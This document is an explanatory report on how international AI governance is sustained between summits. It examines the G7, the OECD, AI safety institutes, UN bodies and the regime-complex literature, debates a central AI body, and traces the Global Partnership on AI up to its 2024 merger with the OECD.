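# Who keeps international AI governance going between summits: the G7, the OECD, the AI safety institutes and the UN as a shared secretariat

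## What a regime complex is and what a secretariat does

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is governments' joint work to agree on rules for AI systems, test those systems and share knowledge about them. No central organisation runs it. The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a series of summits held in different cities, a network of government testing institutes and several United Nations bodies each do part of the work, and many of them change chair or host every year.

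When the chair passes to another country, somebody has to remember the promises made at the last summit and check on them, because the new host has plans of its own. The focus of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, with the European Union also at the table) can shift quickly. Under Italy's chairmanship in 2024, its leaders adopted a mechanism to certify organisations that follow the group's code of conduct on AI, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026). Canada, in the chair in 2025, turned to helping smaller businesses adopt AI. France took over in January 2026 and made imbalances in the world economy its priority. The United States takes the chair in 2027.

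Andrew Wyckoff, a former senior official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), wrote the commentary *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He argued that the network of bodies keeps its own institutional memory and so works as a kind of secretariat. Whether he is right depends on what the bodies are, how they connect and what a secretariat does.

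### The bodies in the web

- The G7's Hiroshima Process, begun in 2023, produced guiding principles, a code of conduct for developers and a reporting framework for advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones in use.
- The OECD is a treaty organisation of mostly rich countries, with a permanent staff in Paris and a set of AI principles dating from 2019.
- The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which brought governments and experts together from 2020, merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024.
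- The international AI summits have met at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and go to Geneva in June 2027.
- AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks; a group of them formed a network in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- The United Nations has a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, which first met in July 2026. Two of its agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, have AI programmes too.
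- The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese proposal of 2025, with Shanghai as its planned seat.

Most AI governance bodies and instruments have little formal structure. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen of them from zero to five, with one point each for a budget, a secretariat, a published charter, voting rules and a clearly defined membership. The OECD principles and GPAI scored four. The Hiroshima Process and the network of institutes scored three, as did the UN's panel and dialogue taken together. The Bletchley and Seoul summits scored two each, and WAICO, which is still only planned, scored one. Only the European Union's AI Act, a regional law, scored five.

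### Regime complexes

In the study of international relations, a regime is a set of agreed rules and procedures that states follow on some issue. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term "regime complex" for "a collective of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical regimes". In a regime complex, several institutions deal with the same issue and none ranks above the others.

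Raustiala and Victor studied the ownership of plant genes. Five sets of international arrangements covered it: a convention on the rights of plant breeders, agreements under the UN's food agency, a network of crop research centres with seed collections, the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property and the UN convention on biodiversity. The trade rules set minimum protection for inventions, while the biodiversity convention promoted the sharing of profits from genetic resources. One seed could fall under both, and governments had not agreed which took precedence. Raustiala and Victor expected that governments would therefore take an issue to whichever forum suited them best, and that negotiators would write broad rules and leave the contradictions for later.

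*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) applies the idea to climate policy and defines a regime complex as "a loosely-coupled set of specific regimes". The paper's 2010 draft places regime complexes somewhere in the middle of a continuum between a single integrated institution with hierarchical rules and scattered bodies with no core and hardly any links. The parts of a regime complex are connected, but there is "no overall architecture that structures the whole set".

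The climate case bears directly on Wyckoff's idea because it shows that bodies in a regime complex can do back-office work for one another. In the draft's account, the scientists' panel on climate change supplied the UN climate convention, on request, with technical material such as procedures for reporting emissions. The World Bank managed money through a separate environment fund to help developing countries take part. But the climate convention also had its own permanent secretariat throughout, and the AI bodies share no such office.

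The term "regime complex" was applied to AI some months before Wyckoff used it. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2024, Klein and Patrick predicted that AI would be governed by a regime complex rather than a single institution. Guey and colleagues now call "regime complex" the standard description. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, call the regime complex "weak". They found some links between the bodies, such as the Hiroshima Process drawing on work by the OECD and GPAI, but judged that the bodies mostly worked in silos. That is awkward for the idea of a distributed secretariat, in which several bodies together do the work of one secretariat, because such an arrangement depends on the links between them.

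### Informal bodies and the yearly chair

The OECD is a formal intergovernmental organisation and the G7 is an informal one, and this difference explains why the handover problem exists. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines both types. States join a formal organisation by ratifying a treaty, and it has a headquarters and a permanent staff. An informal organisation is a recurring meeting of high-level representatives who share explicit expectations but have signed no treaty and employ no secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal counted 149 informal organisations since 1815.

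The G7 is one of the clearest examples. It has no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members, as the French Foreign Ministry explains, and the country in the chair provides the resources for its work. It also has no common budget and no charter that binds a new chair.

Governments deliberately leave informal bodies without a permanent staff, because such a staff can develop aims of its own and doing without one keeps control with the member states. Someone still has to do the paperwork. Vabulas and Snidal write that an informal body usually borrows administrators from a formal organisation or from one of its members, or treats the rotating chair as a temporary secretariat. They also cite a 1970 test by the political scientists Wallace and Singer, which distinguishes a true organisation from a series of conferences by whether its staff does anything between meetings.

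Under a rotating presidency, a different member chairs the body each term and sets its agenda. The G7's term runs from 1 January to 31 December, as the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group (2025) notes in *France Will Host the 2026 G7 Summit in Evian*. According to the Banque de France, the host sets the year's priorities and chairs the ministerial and technical meetings. For 2026, France planned seven ministerial tracks and almost sixty working groups, all of which depend on a chair that passes to the United States on 1 January 2027.

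Some informal bodies make the handover between chairs easier. The G20, a wider group that includes large developing economies, has no secretariat. As Hagebölling shows in *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, it compensates with a troika of the previous, current and next chairs, with sherpas (the leaders' personal representatives) and with information technology. The G7 Research Group reports that Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry proposed in 2025 that the G7 create a troika and a permanent secretariat.

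### Six functions

Treaties define a secretariat's job most plainly because they have to set it out in writing. Article 8 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change requires the secretariat to arrange meetings, compile and pass on reports, help countries gather the information they must submit, report on its own activities and coordinate with the secretariats of other bodies. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a similar list. The climate secretariat's own description, *The Secretariat*, adds monitoring commitments and providing analysis to support negotiators. These duties and the way the G7 runs its year can be grouped into six functions.

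- Records: keeping the agreed texts where the next chair, and everyone else, can find them. For past G7 communiqués the French Foreign Ministry sends readers to an archive at the University of Toronto.
- Agenda preparation: working out what ministers and leaders will discuss, and drafting the papers. In France a department of the French Foreign Ministry that handles the G7, the G20, the OECD and summits prepares the sherpas' meetings.
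- Follow-up of commitments: asking afterwards who did what they promised. The climate secretariat does this by collecting and reviewing data from the countries concerned.
- Expert analysis: giving negotiators facts and concepts they can all work from. The OECD's definition of AI and its scheme for classifying AI systems are products of this kind.
- Convening participants: deciding who comes, and getting them into the room. Canada invited nine countries from outside the G7 to its 2025 summit, a choice that belongs to the chair.
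- Money and staff: paying for all this and employing the people who do it. In 2026 the French Treasury and the Banque de France run the G7's finance meetings with their own officials.

Money and staff are, strictly speaking, a condition for the other five tasks, but they are on the list because they show whom the people doing the work answer to. A chair that controls the staff can also decide what they leave out. The United States, chairing the G20 in 2026, excluded South Africa, a member and the previous host, and in the run-up to the G7's June summit the G20 website did not list the previous year's hosts, as the Global Summitry Project reports in *G7 France 2026, Évian-les-Bains Pre-Summit Discussion*. Excluding the previous chair means that a troika can hardly ease the handover.

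A secretariat with permanent staff can keep asking states to carry out what they agreed to, but it usually cannot make them do so. UNESCO has a full secretariat, and all 193 of its member states adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Yet Roberts and colleagues reported in 2024 that fewer than a quarter of them had worked with UNESCO on the tools for carrying it out. The recommendation is not binding, and states that ignored it faced no consequences.

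### The Brookings claim in three parts

Wyckoff's Brookings commentary appeared on 20 September 2024, two months after the OECD announced its merger with GPAI. Wyckoff writes that the network of institutions, from the G7 to the safety institutes and the summits, "constitutes a 'secretariat' that provides continuity and follow-through" as presidencies rotate. The quotation marks around "secretariat" are Wyckoff's. Nobody appointed this secretariat, and the commentary lists no tasks for it beyond continuity and follow-through.

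Brookings' profile of Wyckoff lists more than a decade as the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, during which the organisation set up a working party on AI. Wyckoff also represented the OECD in G7 and G20 work and retired in July 2023, according to a biography on the OECD's AI site. That is very good experience for judging how a G7 request turns into OECD work, but it also means that the claim favours an arrangement in which Wyckoff's former employer does much of the work between summits.

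The claim bundles together three propositions that could be true or false separately:

- Somebody performs the secretariat functions in the gap between one chair and the next.
- That somebody is another body in the web, as opposed to the outgoing or incoming government.
- The arrangement works better than one standing body would, because it is more agile and harder to capture, that is, harder for one country or industry to bend to its own ends.

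The best available example of continuity is the OECD's AI principles. Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7's digital ministers in 2016, the OECD took on the project, and the result was a set of principles in 2019 that the G20 then drew on. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history in a longer defence of the same view, and Wyckoff is one of its four authors. (The 2024 commentary misdates France's 2019 presidency to 2018.) The work survived three changes of G7 chair in those years, which is evidence that the web of institutions can supply expert analysis across presidencies. It is much weaker evidence that the web can handle follow-up, because checking whether anyone kept to an old text is a different job from writing a new one.

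Work that seems to come from the whole web of institutions may also be the work of a single government. France hosted the AI summit in Paris in 2025, and the French Foreign Ministry describes the country's G7 presidency in 2026 as an opportunity to follow up on it. If France does follow up, work on a summit promise will have continued after the summit, but only because the same government took on the G7 presidency a year later. Who employs the staff is therefore a better guide to who did the work than whose name is on the documents.

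The claim of superiority is the hardest to test, because no standing AI body exists for comparison. Kerry and colleagues compare the web of bodies to the internet, where traffic can continue after a failure at one point because there are many hubs and paths. The comparison holds for any function that at least two bodies can perform. But if only one body collects reports on whether companies keep their promises, its failure would stop follow-up, however many other bodies hold meetings. A rotating chair helps guard against capture by limiting how long any one country is in control, though the G20's treatment of South Africa shows how much a chair can do in a single year.

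Wyckoff calls the networked approach "inherently stronger, more agile, and less prone to capture". Keohane and Victor, theorists of regime complexes, were more cautious. They agreed that such arrangements may be more flexible and adaptable, but wrote that loose coupling does not necessarily make them superior, and that they still have to meet standards such as coherence, effectiveness and accountability. The Brookings commentary concedes that the approach "requires coordination and may introduce some incoherence". The climate and ozone treaties both list coordination with other bodies among their secretariats' duties. It is therefore secretariat work, and somebody still has to be paid to do it in a network with no centre.

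## How many AI governance bodies there are, and whether to merge them

Coordination takes more work as the number of bodies grows, and more still when several do the same job. Researchers have counted more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI governance across borders. Some political leaders and AI developers want a central organisation to take charge. Most researchers who have studied the question advise against one, though the evidence supports some of their arguments better than others.

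### Counting the institutions

The count comes from *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. According to a summary by Guey and colleagues, the paper found that no institution has authority over the rest, the field is concentrated in Europe, and the institutions differ only slightly in what they do.

Geith's conference paper *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* explains how such a map works. It describes a regime complex by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, which roughly mean how many institutions there are, how much they vary, how closely they connect and whether any outranks the others. The map can show the field's growth year by year from 2015 to 2024, but the data end before the UN's panel and dialogue began work. A later handbook chapter, *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026), also compares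 AI with other issues that cross borders.

The lack of hierarchy is unsurprising because it is part of the definition of a regime complex. The weak division of labour matters more for Wyckoff's idea of a distributed secretariat, which would work best if one body kept the records, another followed up on commitments and a third supplied analysis. If many bodies do similar things instead, they may write several sets of principles while nobody takes responsibility for checking whether they are followed.

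People also give larger numbers, mostly because they are counting documents. Kerry and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found 200 sets of ethical principles and frameworks, and a British database with some 254 AI standards published or in preparation. A set of principles can stay on a website for years without anyone working on it, so these figures are little help in identifying who does the work between summits.

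Only a few states take part continuously in the most important international efforts, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025). Natorski distinguishes between governments adding AI to the agendas of existing organisations and setting up new bodies for AI alone. Companies and civil society take part in both, but states still decide the agenda, the wording of texts and how to carry them out. An office that keeps the work going between meetings would therefore still take its instructions from governments.

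### Fifteen cases on a common scale

Guey and colleagues looked at what each body is for in a smaller sample. They picked fifteen prominent instruments and institutions to represent four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, universal UN bodies, regional strategies from the global South, and initiatives led by China. Each case had to be international and contain at least one explicit commitment on AI governance.

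Besides the five-point formalisation score, which counts features such as a charter and a budget, they built an orientation index to compare the values in each founding text. The coders gave each value 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how much the text emphasises it, and then calculated:

$$\text{orientation} = (\text{sovereignty} + \text{development} + \text{openness}) - (\text{rights} + \text{safety})$$

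A negative score means that rights and safety dominate. The scale runs from −2 to +3 because three values raise the score and only two lower it. The researchers also rated how open each body's membership is, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a universal body, and how much it emphasises development, from 0 to 2.

| Body or instrument | Who may join | Breadth | Orientation | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
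| Hiroshima Process | States that share certain values | 0.30 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States that share certain values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 0 |
| OECD AI principles | States with certain capabilities | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0 |
| GPAI | States that share certain values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 1 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 2 |
| WAICO | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 2 |

The index shows which way a body leans, but a positive score does not mean that the body neglects safety, because different combinations of points can give the same score. The Hiroshima Process would score −1.5 if its texts earned a full point each for rights and safety and half a point for openness, but also if they earned 1.5 points in total for rights and safety and none for the other values. WAICO's +2.0 is just as ambiguous. The Chinese action plan published alongside the WAICO proposal lists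 safety and controllability among its principles. If that earned a full point, then sovereignty, development and openness must each have earned one too, since 3 − 1 = 2. A text that did not address safety could get the same score with only two points for the other values.

The formalisation scores are more puzzling. The Hiroshima Process got three points out of five, yet the G7 has no secretariat, budget or binding charter, which should leave it with two at most. The third point may come from treating the published code of conduct as a charter, or from counting the OECD's staff as the secretariat. The OECD principles present a similar problem. They are a text with no budget of their own, so most of their four points must belong to the OECD. The score measures how much institutional machinery supports an instrument, but not who owns that machinery, which one needs to know to judge Wyckoff's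 claim.

The clearest pattern in the data is that bodies which screen their members for shared values lean towards rights and safety, while bodies open to any state give more weight to sovereignty and development. None of the eight Western and like-minded cases scored high on development, but six of the other seven did. Anyone merging these bodies would have to choose one admission rule and one purpose for the new body.

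This pattern comes from a draft dated June 2026, and nobody has yet checked whether a second team of coders would reach the same scores. Guey and colleagues chose the sample by hand to cover the four groups, so it does not show what share of all AI bodies leans either way. They also coded WAICO from its proposed design but several of the others from negotiated legal texts, and founding statements tend to be broader than treaties. WAICO's formalisation score of one may already be out of date. The political science blog The Loop reports in *Who moves next in the global AI race?* that China announced the organisation in July 2026 with 29 founding members.

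### The case for a central body

In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, co-founders of the AI company OpenAI, proposed a counterpart for superintelligence to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, as Klein and Patrick recount. Many other proposals followed. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts the proposals into seven models, including a scientific panel, a body that enforces restrictions and one that shares out the benefits of AI. By Natorski's count, it reviews 47 proposals. Most of the models would give a new organisation one job and leave the existing bodies in place rather than merge them.

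*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) is the fullest comparison of the two approaches. It defines centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is close to fully centralised, with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in charge of most of it, while environmental policy is largely decentralised.

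Environmental treaties show what can go wrong when nobody is in charge. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol made the goals of another environmental treaty harder to meet. Governments took decades to amend it. The WTO, by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

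A central body could also limit forum shopping, in which a government or company takes an issue to whichever venue suits it. When developing countries wanted a UN trade and development conference to deal with intellectual property, rich countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. Roberts and colleagues say companies could do the same with AI standards, because several organisations have overlapping remits.

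AI governance has over a hundred institutions and no hierarchy among them, which leaves plenty of room for forum shopping, though not for every state. Only four of the fifteen cases sampled by Guey and colleagues are open to any state, and two of those are Chinese initiatives. France can raise an issue in the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the EU as well as at the UN, while a small state outside those groups has far fewer forums to choose from. This fits the observation by Cihon and colleagues that success at forum shopping depends on power and that the United States has led most of the successful cases. A central body would reduce the strongest states' choices, which is a good reason to want one but also a reason to doubt that those states would agree to it.

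But forum shopping sometimes helps. Campaigners against landmines gave up on a slow UN forum and won a ban outside it, through the Ottawa Treaty. A single AI body with sole authority would close off that route for AI.

The mapping best supports the complaint about duplicated work. Every organisation that takes up AI has to hire its own machine-learning experts, who are scarce and expensive, and governments have to report to each organisation. The finding that AI institutions differ only weakly in function suggests that much of this effort overlaps. Kerry and colleagues accept that there is some overlap but regard it as natural experiments, in which some efforts succeed and others fail. That is a fair reply only if somebody compares the results and the failed efforts close down, and no organisation currently has that task.

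Small states and civil society groups suffer most from the number of meetings, because they cannot send people to all of them. Natorski observes that few states take part continuously, which is consistent with this but does not show that cost is the reason. Many of the absent states could not have joined the G7 or the OECD even if they had the money. A single body would save these states travel and staff, but it would help them much more if it also admitted every state. Merging the Western clubs under their present admission rules would not help the countries they exclude.

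### The case against merging

Cihon and colleagues warn that governments are slow to build large institutions. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947 nineteen countries agreed in eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, while the trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a cut of 38 per cent. But these figures are better evidence about the effect of the number of parties than about the effect of centralisation. A central AI body with a dozen members might move quickly, while a loose arrangement that needed the consent of 125 governments would still be slow.

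A central institution may also be brittle. It gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, everything in its remit fails with it, whereas a regime complex collapses only if all its parts break at once. But Cihon and colleagues also point out that the richest companies and governments can afford to send people to every forum, so many small bodies may be just as easy to capture as one large one. Wyckoff's commentary calls the networked approach less prone to capture but leaves out this point.

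The strongest objection, which the sample of fifteen supports, is the trade-off between breadth and depth. Agreements rarely have both many members and demanding rules. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Nobody has yet built an AI institution that is both universal and well equipped. Among the AI cases, none of the four open to all states scores above three for formalisation, and all four that score four or five have a breadth of 0.50 or less. However, the sample is small, and having a charter and a budget is not the same as having demanding rules.

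Roberts and colleagues think structure is only part of the problem. They describe first-order cooperation problems, which arise because no world government can enforce agreements, so states have to guess at one another's intentions. AI makes this worse because governments see it as a source of economic and military advantage. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council that such controls undermine cooperation. Second-order problems come from the institutions themselves, which have more members than they once did, face harder questions and have often failed to adapt.

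A merger might ease some of the second-order problems, but it would not reduce the distrust. For example, all G20 members support fairness in AI. Roberts and colleagues note that the EU took this to mean banning facial recognition technologies, while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity in the name of social stability. The EU and China would still have adopted these policies if a single organisation had written a single text.

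They also doubt the comparison with nuclear inspection. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, when governments agreed that nuclear weapons threatened everyone's survival. In their view, AI lacks both that consensus and the physical bottlenecks in materials that inspectors can control. They would instead strengthen the existing regime complex by aligning goals, sharing more information, building partnerships between institutions and creating ways to settle conflicts. An expert body would supply the common goals. They would prefer the UN for this role but doubt that it is feasible, so they suggest the OECD as a stopgap, perhaps with a mandate from the G20. The G20 has already delegated parts of international tax policy to the OECD.

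They expect some states to ignore the OECD's work because most of its members are European. AI governance bodies in general are concentrated in Europe, so almost any secretariat assembled from the existing ones would have the same problem.

Klein and Patrick reach a similar position by looking at four jobs that need doing: building a shared scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, spreading access to AI, and protecting collective security. Each calls for different participants. The UN can bring in everyone for access and development, but a small group of capable states may be the only workable forum for a security problem. Some bodies may also need companies as formal members. Klein and Patrick therefore expect many overlapping coalitions, each with its own membership.

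Klein and Patrick's argument assumes that the institutions will specialise, but the count of more than a hundred institutions found little specialisation by function. Either the field is too young for them to have specialised yet, or they will not do so without help. Klein and Patrick themselves warn of incoherence, gaps and redundancy where no institution has authority and not even a "high-level conductor" directs the players. They cite the example of cyberspace, where quarrels between the major powers have badly split governance. They propose that countries negotiate shared principles at the outset.

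### The Brookings network and its follow-up

Kerry and colleagues make the most confident case for leaving the bodies separate. They call consolidation "premature and ill-suited" to a technology that changes so fast. Their report presents a map of the world's internet cables and hubs alongside AI investment figures of $763 billion for the United States and $97 billion for China. AI companies and early AI policy mostly appeared in the places that have the most connections and money. They argue that governance has to be able to shift as both of these do.

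They expect cooperation to grow outwards from small groups. Like-minded countries can cooperate most deeply, while wider bodies have less common ground. For military AI, the core group has to be the United States and China, because no broader agreement is possible without them. Governments have already turned down some central functions at the UN. An advisory body proposed a fund for building AI capacity, run by the UN Secretariat, and a new office to coordinate standards. The General Assembly did not support the fund, and the agreement that governments adopted in 2024 did not take up the proposal for the office.

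The report's other model is the way the internet is run. The internet has no central governing body, and a loose set of organisations agrees on its technical rules. But one of these, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), is a standing corporation with a board that manages the system of domain names and numbers. Traffic can take many routes, but addresses need a single register because rival registers would conflict. As a model, the internet supports having many forums for discussion and a single permanent office for any task that only works when one organisation does it. Keeping a register of what governments and companies have promised could well be such a task.

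More recent writing also favours distribution. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that diverse forums are aligning on how to apply AI to shared problems without demanding uniform rules. National policy offers some support for this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares twenty governments that are not among the leading AI powers. Almost all of them cover four common functions and describe these in much the same language, which they take from a handful of international sources. They differ in nearly everything else, including which systems the rules cover and which regulator applies them. So common language does spread without a central authority, but a company that operates in several of these places still has to meet different rules in each.

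The Brookings group has since moved towards active coordination. In April 2026 it held a discussion of a draft report, "Decoding AI Governance". *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes the draft; Kerry and Wyckoff are among the authors. The draft sorts policy instruments into a stack by how abstract they are. Between 2020 and 2025 the stack grew from eight layers to fifteen. A second tool plots the instruments by theme, such as safety or transparency.

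The third tool traces how instruments connect. An "anchor" is a text that others build on, and a "hook" is the link from a later instrument back to it. The reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct can be both. It anchors instruments for identifying and managing risks, and it works as a hook when a company connects its report to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. The draft argues that well-connected instruments can keep the system coherent even if the rules never converge. This could also save firms work. If somebody shows which requirements of one framework match those of another, a firm that complies with the first can see how much of the second it has already met.

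Participants in the discussion broadly agreed that the number of instruments is not in itself a problem, but some said that the work of reconciling overlapping requirements falls hardest on small organisations and public bodies. Advocates of centralisation make a similar argument about small states. These participants also warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many texts count as foundational that the label stops being useful. The remarks were anonymous and made at an event run by supporters of the network approach, so the agreement on the first point is weak evidence. The complaint about overlapping requirements deserves more weight because it goes against the organisers' position.

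Participants asked for the map to be kept up to date, since the landscape can change within a week, and some suggested combining it with the OECD's existing databases, one of which covers policies in more than 80 countries. Cihon and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2020. They wanted someone to use surveys, network analysis and software that compares texts to monitor whether the AI bodies contradict one another, take steps to work together and fill gaps on their own initiative. Either the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN's Chief Executives Board, which coordinates the UN's agencies, would regularly review the results, and governments could use them to decide whether to centralise further. Both proposals leave the separate bodies in place and give the ongoing work to an organisation that already has permanent staff.

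## The Global Partnership on AI and its merger with the OECD

For four years the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had an annually rotating chair, a troika of chairs and a secretariat housed at the OECD, so it was better equipped for handovers than the G7 is. But it had so much trouble with money, staff and its own purpose that its members merged it into the OECD's AI work in July 2024. Most of Wyckoff's Brookings commentary explains why.

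### From climate-style panel to partnership

On 7 June 2018, just before Canada hosted the G7 summit, Canada and France called for an international study group on AI. Under the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), government experts and outside specialists would work independently, supported by "a small permanent structure". In December the two governments announced a broad mandate for the group, now named the International Panel on AI. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reports that they modelled it on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Under the mandate, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request "in order to guide AI policy development", and would look for gaps in the work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN.

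The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2019) confirms that Canada chaired the G7 in 2018, not in 2017 as the Brookings commentary states. France, which had co-written the plan, took over in 2019, which helps to explain how the plan survived its first handover. The next handover was harder because the United States, which was due to chair the G7 in 2020, was the only member that opposed the panel.

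White House officials feared that the panel would damage American technology companies, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020), although it could not regulate companies and its recommendations would not be binding. Cédric O, then France's digital minister, told WIRED that there was "a common consensus but for one country". The United States joined on 28 May 2020, citing the need to counter China. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties, according to the Inquirer's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020).

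Wyckoff writes that the United States supported housing the secretariat at the OECD and suggested the OECD's AI principles as GPAI's foundation. He also writes that American membership led to the change of name from "panel" to "partnership". That cannot be quite right, because the Government of Canada (2019) was already using the new name on 6 September 2019, more than eight months before the United States joined. The change may have been a concession to persuade the United States to join.

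GPAI began on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries, including India, Mexico and Singapore, and the European Union as founding members. The UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave it a narrower purpose than the 2018 mandate had. GPAI was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. Four expert groups would work on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

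### Who did the work

The small secretariat at the OECD served the governments. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), it planned meetings of ministers and officials, wrote papers and minutes, kept the correspondence and ran the election of the next chair. It could coordinate administrative matters, but not "any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. Every GPAI publication had to carry a notice that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD.

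The experts were unpaid and relied on centres in Montreal and Paris to organise their meetings and support their projects. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, handled responsible AI and data governance, according to its *Rapport d'activités* (2025). Inria, a French public research institute for computing, handled the other two themes. A third centre, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology in Tokyo, joined later and works mainly on generative AI.

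Three countries shared the job of chairing in staggered one-year terms, and the incoming chair proposed the following year's themes. Each new chair therefore had a year to prepare and stayed on for a year afterwards to help its successor. At the July 2024 ministerial meeting, India was chair, Japan was outgoing chair and Serbia was incoming chair (Press Information Bureau, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024*, 2024). But the people who knew what governments had decided worked in one office, and those who knew the research worked in other offices for different employers.

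### Ownership, money and purpose

Wyckoff argues in a Brookings commentary that members felt little ownership of GPAI because two countries oversaw all the substantive work, and that other countries' AI institutes, and even the OECD, had no clear way to contribute. The 2022 rules look fairer. A council of all members approved the themes and projects, the OECD was invited to every working group, and members could offer their own national institutes to support a project. But these rules had been revised, possibly in response to the complaint.

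The announcement of the Montreal centre helps explain the complaint. Governments such as South Korea's and Australia's could vote on the centre's projects, but part of its mission was to study how Canada could commercialise and adopt AI. Quebec's minister of international relations, Nadine Girault, said the agreement reaffirmed the province's commitment to "expanding its power of influence".

The secretariat's funding was uncertain because members paid for it in equal but voluntary shares. To attract members, GPAI's founders had let them expect that contributions would be minimal or in kind, according to the Brookings commentary. The uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover, which is especially damaging in an office that has to provide continuity from year to year. The centres had separate funds. Canada promised the one in Montreal up to C$10 million over five years, and Quebec added C$5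 million. Other members could not easily add to this, because it is very hard for one government to fund another's centre.

Wyckoff concludes from this experience that any new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or $25 million to $35 million in all. The commentary gives no breakdown, so the figure is best treated as an experienced official's estimate.

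By a rough estimate, GPAI as a whole may have come close to Wyckoff's minimum. Shortly before the merger, each member's share for the secretariat was €54,000 a year, which would have raised about €1.6 million if all 29 members had paid. Montreal's funding of as much as C$3 million a year would bring the total to nearly $4 million, not counting the centres in Paris and Tokyo. But GPAI had no guarantee that the money would keep coming and no way to move it to where it was needed.

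The experts and the governments also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Experts who joined expected to recommend policies, and the 2018 mandate gave them good reason to. The United States and some large European countries wanted GPAI to supply practical tools, and insisted that policy was a job for officials, who already met at places like the OECD. The governments prevailed in the 2022 terms, which said GPAI would apply agreed principles "rather than [develop] high-level AI norms or policy".

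Wyckoff says that this confusion led to few useful outputs, while the OECD's own expert network produced things governments could use, such as a definition of AI and work on tracking AI incidents. CEIMIA's figures suggest more activity. It counts 87 project outputs between 2021 and March 2025, 35 of them from the year of the merger, and reports that more than 60 organisations have tested or adopted its results. However, the total includes CEIMIA's own projects as well as GPAI's, and the number of outputs does not show how useful they were.

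### An expert's account

Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin whom Germany nominated to GPAI's first group of experts, puts more of the blame on governments. *Going Nuclear?*, an article she wrote with Backovsky before the merger, describes GPAI as "continuously stifled by national interference". It says the first Trump administration demanded the clause about norms. People originally understood the clause to mean that GPAI could not make binding policy as the European Union does. But for GPAI's first three years, its steering committee took the clause to mean that experts could not study AI governance at all. This astonished observers at the UN, who had thought governance was the whole point.

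The article also reports that most of GPAI's experts had no contact with the governments that had nominated them, and that the experts sat in the audience at the first two annual meetings. Japan improved this when it hosted the 2022 meeting. Between meetings, the experts proposed their own projects, and the steering committee chose among them without explaining its decisions. At the Tokyo meeting, government representatives spent much of their time trying and failing to persuade one member to let another democracy join.

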